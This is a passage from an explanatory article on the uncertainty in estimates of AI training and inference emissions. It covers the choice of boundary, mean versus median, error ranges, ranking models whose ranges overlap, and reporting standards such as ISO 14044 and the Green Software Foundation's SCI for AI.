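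Google's breakdown shows how much the system boundary could change the estimate. If the 0.34 Wh covers only the accelerators, Google's ratio of total to accelerator energy (1.72) would raise it to 0.58 Wh. If it comes from a benchmark on well-filled machines, Google's 2.4-fold gap between the narrow and full methods would raise it to about 0.8 Wh. If it already covers everything, it stays at 0.34 Wh.

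The two published figures are also different statistics, since ChatGPT's is an "average" and Gemini's is a median. In Garland and Heneghan's simulated university, the mean request used 2.7 times as much energy as the median. If Gemini prompts had the same ratio, Google's median of 0.24 Wh would correspond to a mean of about 0.64 Wh. So the published figures aren't enough to determine whether a ChatGPT query or a Gemini prompt uses more energy.

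Another common fault is quoting a lower bound as a best estimate. Most published training figures count only the GPUs' electricity, sometimes multiplied by a PUE, and Bashir and colleagues say readers should treat them as lower bounds. BLOOM's 24.7 tonnes is one of these figures. Wang and colleagues checked their method against this disclosed figure, and their estimate of 25 tonnes matched it almost exactly.

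The match is not very impressive, because the 25-tonne figure seems to leave out the method's own overheads. The method adds 20% for other server parts, 350 watts per server for fixed loads and a PUE of 1.2. With these overheads, BLOOM's 1.08 million GPU-hours, in servers of eight GPUs, come to about 39 tonnes. The comparison therefore mainly shows that both figures cover the GPUs alone.

Wang and colleagues give their total of 60,000 tonnes a range of ±24,000 but also call it a conservative lower bound. Both descriptions can be right, because the total is a best estimate for the final runs of 5,227 popular open models and a lower bound for all open models. Anyone quoting the number should say which they mean.

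Errors can be ambiguous too. When Wang and colleagues hid data from well-documented models and estimated them again, their main text says that 90% of the Tier 2 estimates "differ by no more than" about 1.2 times. A reader would conclude that if a model really emitted 100 tonnes, the estimate would usually fall between about 83 and 120. But the appendix gives 1.20 as the relative error at the 90th percentile:

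```
relative error = |estimate − true value| ÷ true value
```

A relative error of 1.20 means the estimate is wrong by 120% of the true value, so an estimate of 220 tonnes for the 100-tonne model would still be within the limit. The appendix also gives a median error of 57%, which rules out the optimistic reading that nine in ten estimates are within 20% of the true value. Reporting the ratio of estimate to true value, with separate limits for overestimates and underestimates, would avoid the confusion.

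Checking a figure against a well-known model can reveal other mistakes. Wang and colleagues propose emissions per unit of computation as a standard measure, and give an average of 0.13 tonnes per exaFLOP for language models. GPT-3 took 314,000 exaFLOPs, so this average implies about 41,000 tonnes, 74 times the 552 tonnes calculated from OpenAI's data. Either the unit is wrong, or small, inefficient runs dominate the average. In either case, the average is unsuitable for estimating a large model's emissions.

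### Ranking two models whose ranges overlap

In the earlier example, the second model used twice as much electricity as the 640-tonne one, and their emissions ranges overlap. The second model could have emitted less only if the first estimate were far too low and the second far too high at the same time. Readers often wrongly conclude from such an overlap that nobody can say which model emitted more.

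If the two models trained in the same data centre, only the errors in their accelerator energy can change the order. The chance that the second model really emitted more depends on the gap between them and on what is known:

| Where the models trained | Accelerator energy | Estimated at 1.3 times the first | Estimated at twice the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different data centres | Estimated | 75% | 96% |
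| Same data centre | Estimated | 82% | 99% |
| Different data centres | Metered to within 5% | 85% | over 99% |
| Same data centre | Metered to within 5% | over 99% | over 99% |

A ranking of two models by emissions is fairly reliable when their estimates differ by a factor of two, even if the errors are independent. A 30% difference makes the ranking doubtful unless energy use was metered and both models ran in the same data centre.

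The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* applies the same principle to software changes. Anyone who reports an improvement must calculate the "before" and "after" scores with the same methods, measurements and assumptions. Most errors then affect both scores and cancel out in the comparison.

Using the same method for two models does not always make the errors cancel. Suppose both estimates use the world average of 445 g per kWh, but one model was trained in France and the other in Poland. The first estimate will be far too high and the second too low. The errors cancel only if the assumed value is wrong by the same proportion for both models.

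Readers can't work out the range of a ratio from two separate ranges, so a comparison needs its own line giving the ratio and its range under each accounting method. Suppose the second model's developer bought certificates for three-quarters of its electricity and the first model's developer bought none. Based on the local grid's emissions, the second model emitted 2.0 times as much as the first (1.1–3.6). Counting the certificates, it emitted 0.5 times as much (0.28–0.89). The ranking depends on the method, but is fairly certain under each one.

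### Are wide ranges any use?

Whether an estimate of 380 to 1,100 tonnes for a training run is too wide to be useful depends on the decision. At an illustrative carbon price of $100 a tonne, the emissions would cost between $38,000 and $110,000. Renting 400-watt accelerators for the run at $2 an hour each would cost about $5 million. A developer deciding whether the carbon cost makes the run too expensive would therefore reach the same answer at either end of the range.

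The range is less helpful when a threshold falls inside it. If a company required extra approval for runs above 600 tonnes, the estimate would give about a 59% chance that this run needed it. A manager given only the single figure of 640 tonnes would conclude that it did, without knowing that there was a 41% chance of being wrong. With the range, the manager can see the need to get the accelerator energy before deciding.

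Cook and colleagues reviewed ways of assessing AI's net effect on emissions, including any savings it brings elsewhere, and concluded that current frameworks aren't accurate enough to inform decisions about it. A narrower range wouldn't fix that if the calculation left out the savings or estimated them badly.

Many actions cut emissions by the same proportion whatever the true value is, so uncertainty need not become the excuse to wait that critics also worry about. Moving the 640-tonne run to a grid with a quarter of the carbon intensity would cut its location-based emissions by three-quarters, or between 280 and 820 tonnes. Even the low end may justify the move. Bashir and colleagues likewise argue that measuring consistently and stating the flaws is better than waiting for a consensus that may never come.

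A more serious risk is that companies will use wide ranges to avoid sharing what they know. A developer with its own energy meters could appear open by publishing the range an outsider would estimate, 380 to 1,100 tonnes, even though it could narrow that to about 590 to 700. If the report lists missing information separately from measurement error, readers can see that the developer either hasn't measured its energy use or isn't sharing the result.

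Withholding emissions data also hurts companies. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) argues that missing data leads to misconceptions, and that the resulting overestimates damage developers' reputations and make them even less willing to disclose. An outside range with a high upper end gives an efficient developer a reason to publish its own figure, but not a developer whose emissions are near that upper end, so ranges can't replace a duty to disclose.

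The best argument against ranges is that people can compare products only if everyone uses the same rule, even an arbitrary one. Car buyers use official fuel-consumption figures from a fixed test, although their own driving will give different results. For AI, the standard number might be energy use alone, without a carbon figure. In its paper on the EU AI Act, the Green Software Foundation acknowledges a case for this, because regulators can check kilowatt-hours more easily and compare them across countries.

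A standard rule for what to count would remove the sixfold gap in the filled-in report between counting only the final run and counting the whole project. The standard figure would still need a range, because the underlying facts would be no better known. A report could still include other rows below the standard one.

An arbitrary rule can also make a model that emits more look better. If the standard were emissions per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters that emitted 640 tonnes would score 6.4 milligrams per parameter, while one with 200 billion that emitted 960 tonnes would score 4.8. The second would look 25% better despite emitting 50% more. Reporting a standard total for each model, along with its electricity use, would avoid this problem.

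### What the standards settle

ISO 14044, the general standard for life cycle assessment, specifies how to present a study more than what to count. Anyone who gives results to a third party, in any form, must prepare a report. The table of contents in Standards Australia's *AS ISO 14044* (2019) lists checks of completeness, sensitivity and consistency, and a separate clause on comparisons meant for the public. Such comparisons must use equivalent functional units, so a company can't fairly compare its short answers with a rival's long ones. BSI's *Environmental management life cycle assessment*, a companion document, adds guidance on handling uncertainties and limitations in any footprint study.

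The estimator still decides where to draw the system boundary. An edition of ISO 14040, which sets out the principles behind ISO 14044, states that such choices may be subjective.

The Green Software Foundation's method is more specific. Its specification for software in general defines the score as a rate:

```
score = (energy × carbon intensity + share of embodied emissions) ÷ functional units
```

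The energy counted in the score should include machines that are reserved but idle, and the score must include a share of the hardware's embodied emissions. Clean-energy contracts and offsets can't lower the score. Whoever publishes a score must also publish the boundary and the method, but doesn't have to publish an uncertainty range.

The foundation's current specification accepts average, short-run marginal or long-run marginal carbon intensity, so two valid scores for the same software could differ by a factor of two or more. The version that ISO (2024) published as an international standard may be stricter on this point, since it has a clause headed "Location-based marginal carbon intensity".

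The Green Software Foundation ratified an AI extension, SCI for AI, in December 2025. Its *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose* gives the second quarter of 2026 as the planned date for submitting the extension to ISO. The extension scores two parts of a model's life separately. The provider score covers data preparation, training and other development, and is expressed per FLOP, per training token or per parameter. The consumer score covers running the model, and is expressed per token for language models or per image for image generators.

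With this split, nobody has to forecast how many requests a model will answer, because training emissions are not divided among them. A user who wants the full emissions of one answer still has to do that division. A provider can also choose whichever of the three units makes its model look best. The foundation admits that it does not require independent checks of the scores, and that manufacturers rarely publish the hardware data they need.

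Even a willing organisation can find the method difficult to apply. The Green Software Foundation describes one whose software ran on somebody else's hardware. The team knew how much data moved through the system but not how much power the hardware used.

Product category rules could settle more, because they fix the boundary for a whole type of product, so every manufacturer counts the same stages. Bashir and colleagues think a full set for AI training would be premature, and propose reporting tiers instead. In the first tier, a developer would report the full electricity use of the final run, a public estimate for the hardware, and emissions based on the grid's yearly average. The second would add data that companies could collect but mostly don't, such as the computing used for experiments. The third would cover choices that need an industry-wide agreement.

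| | Boundary | Carbon intensity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14044 | Estimator decides and justifies exclusions | Estimator decides | Sensitivity check |
| SCI for AI | Separate provider and consumer scores | Local grid, average or marginal | No range required |
| Proposed first tier | Final run, with hardware | Local grid, yearly average | Size of each exclusion |

The 640-tonne estimate would nearly meet the first tier; it lacks only a figure for the hardware. In December 2025, the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, and the German research institute Fraunhofer IZM announced a related effort to write category rules for data-centre equipment.

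Rules like these could change published results a great deal. In a study held by the University of Bristol, Cook and colleagues reworked a published case to follow the principles that most frameworks share, and the result changed substantially. The original calculation evidently hadn't followed those principles, even though most frameworks agree on them.

When a common rule arrives, some AI companies' totals may jump or fall even though their models have not changed. A company that switches methods can avoid misleading readers by recalculating its old figures and publishing both versions for at least one year.
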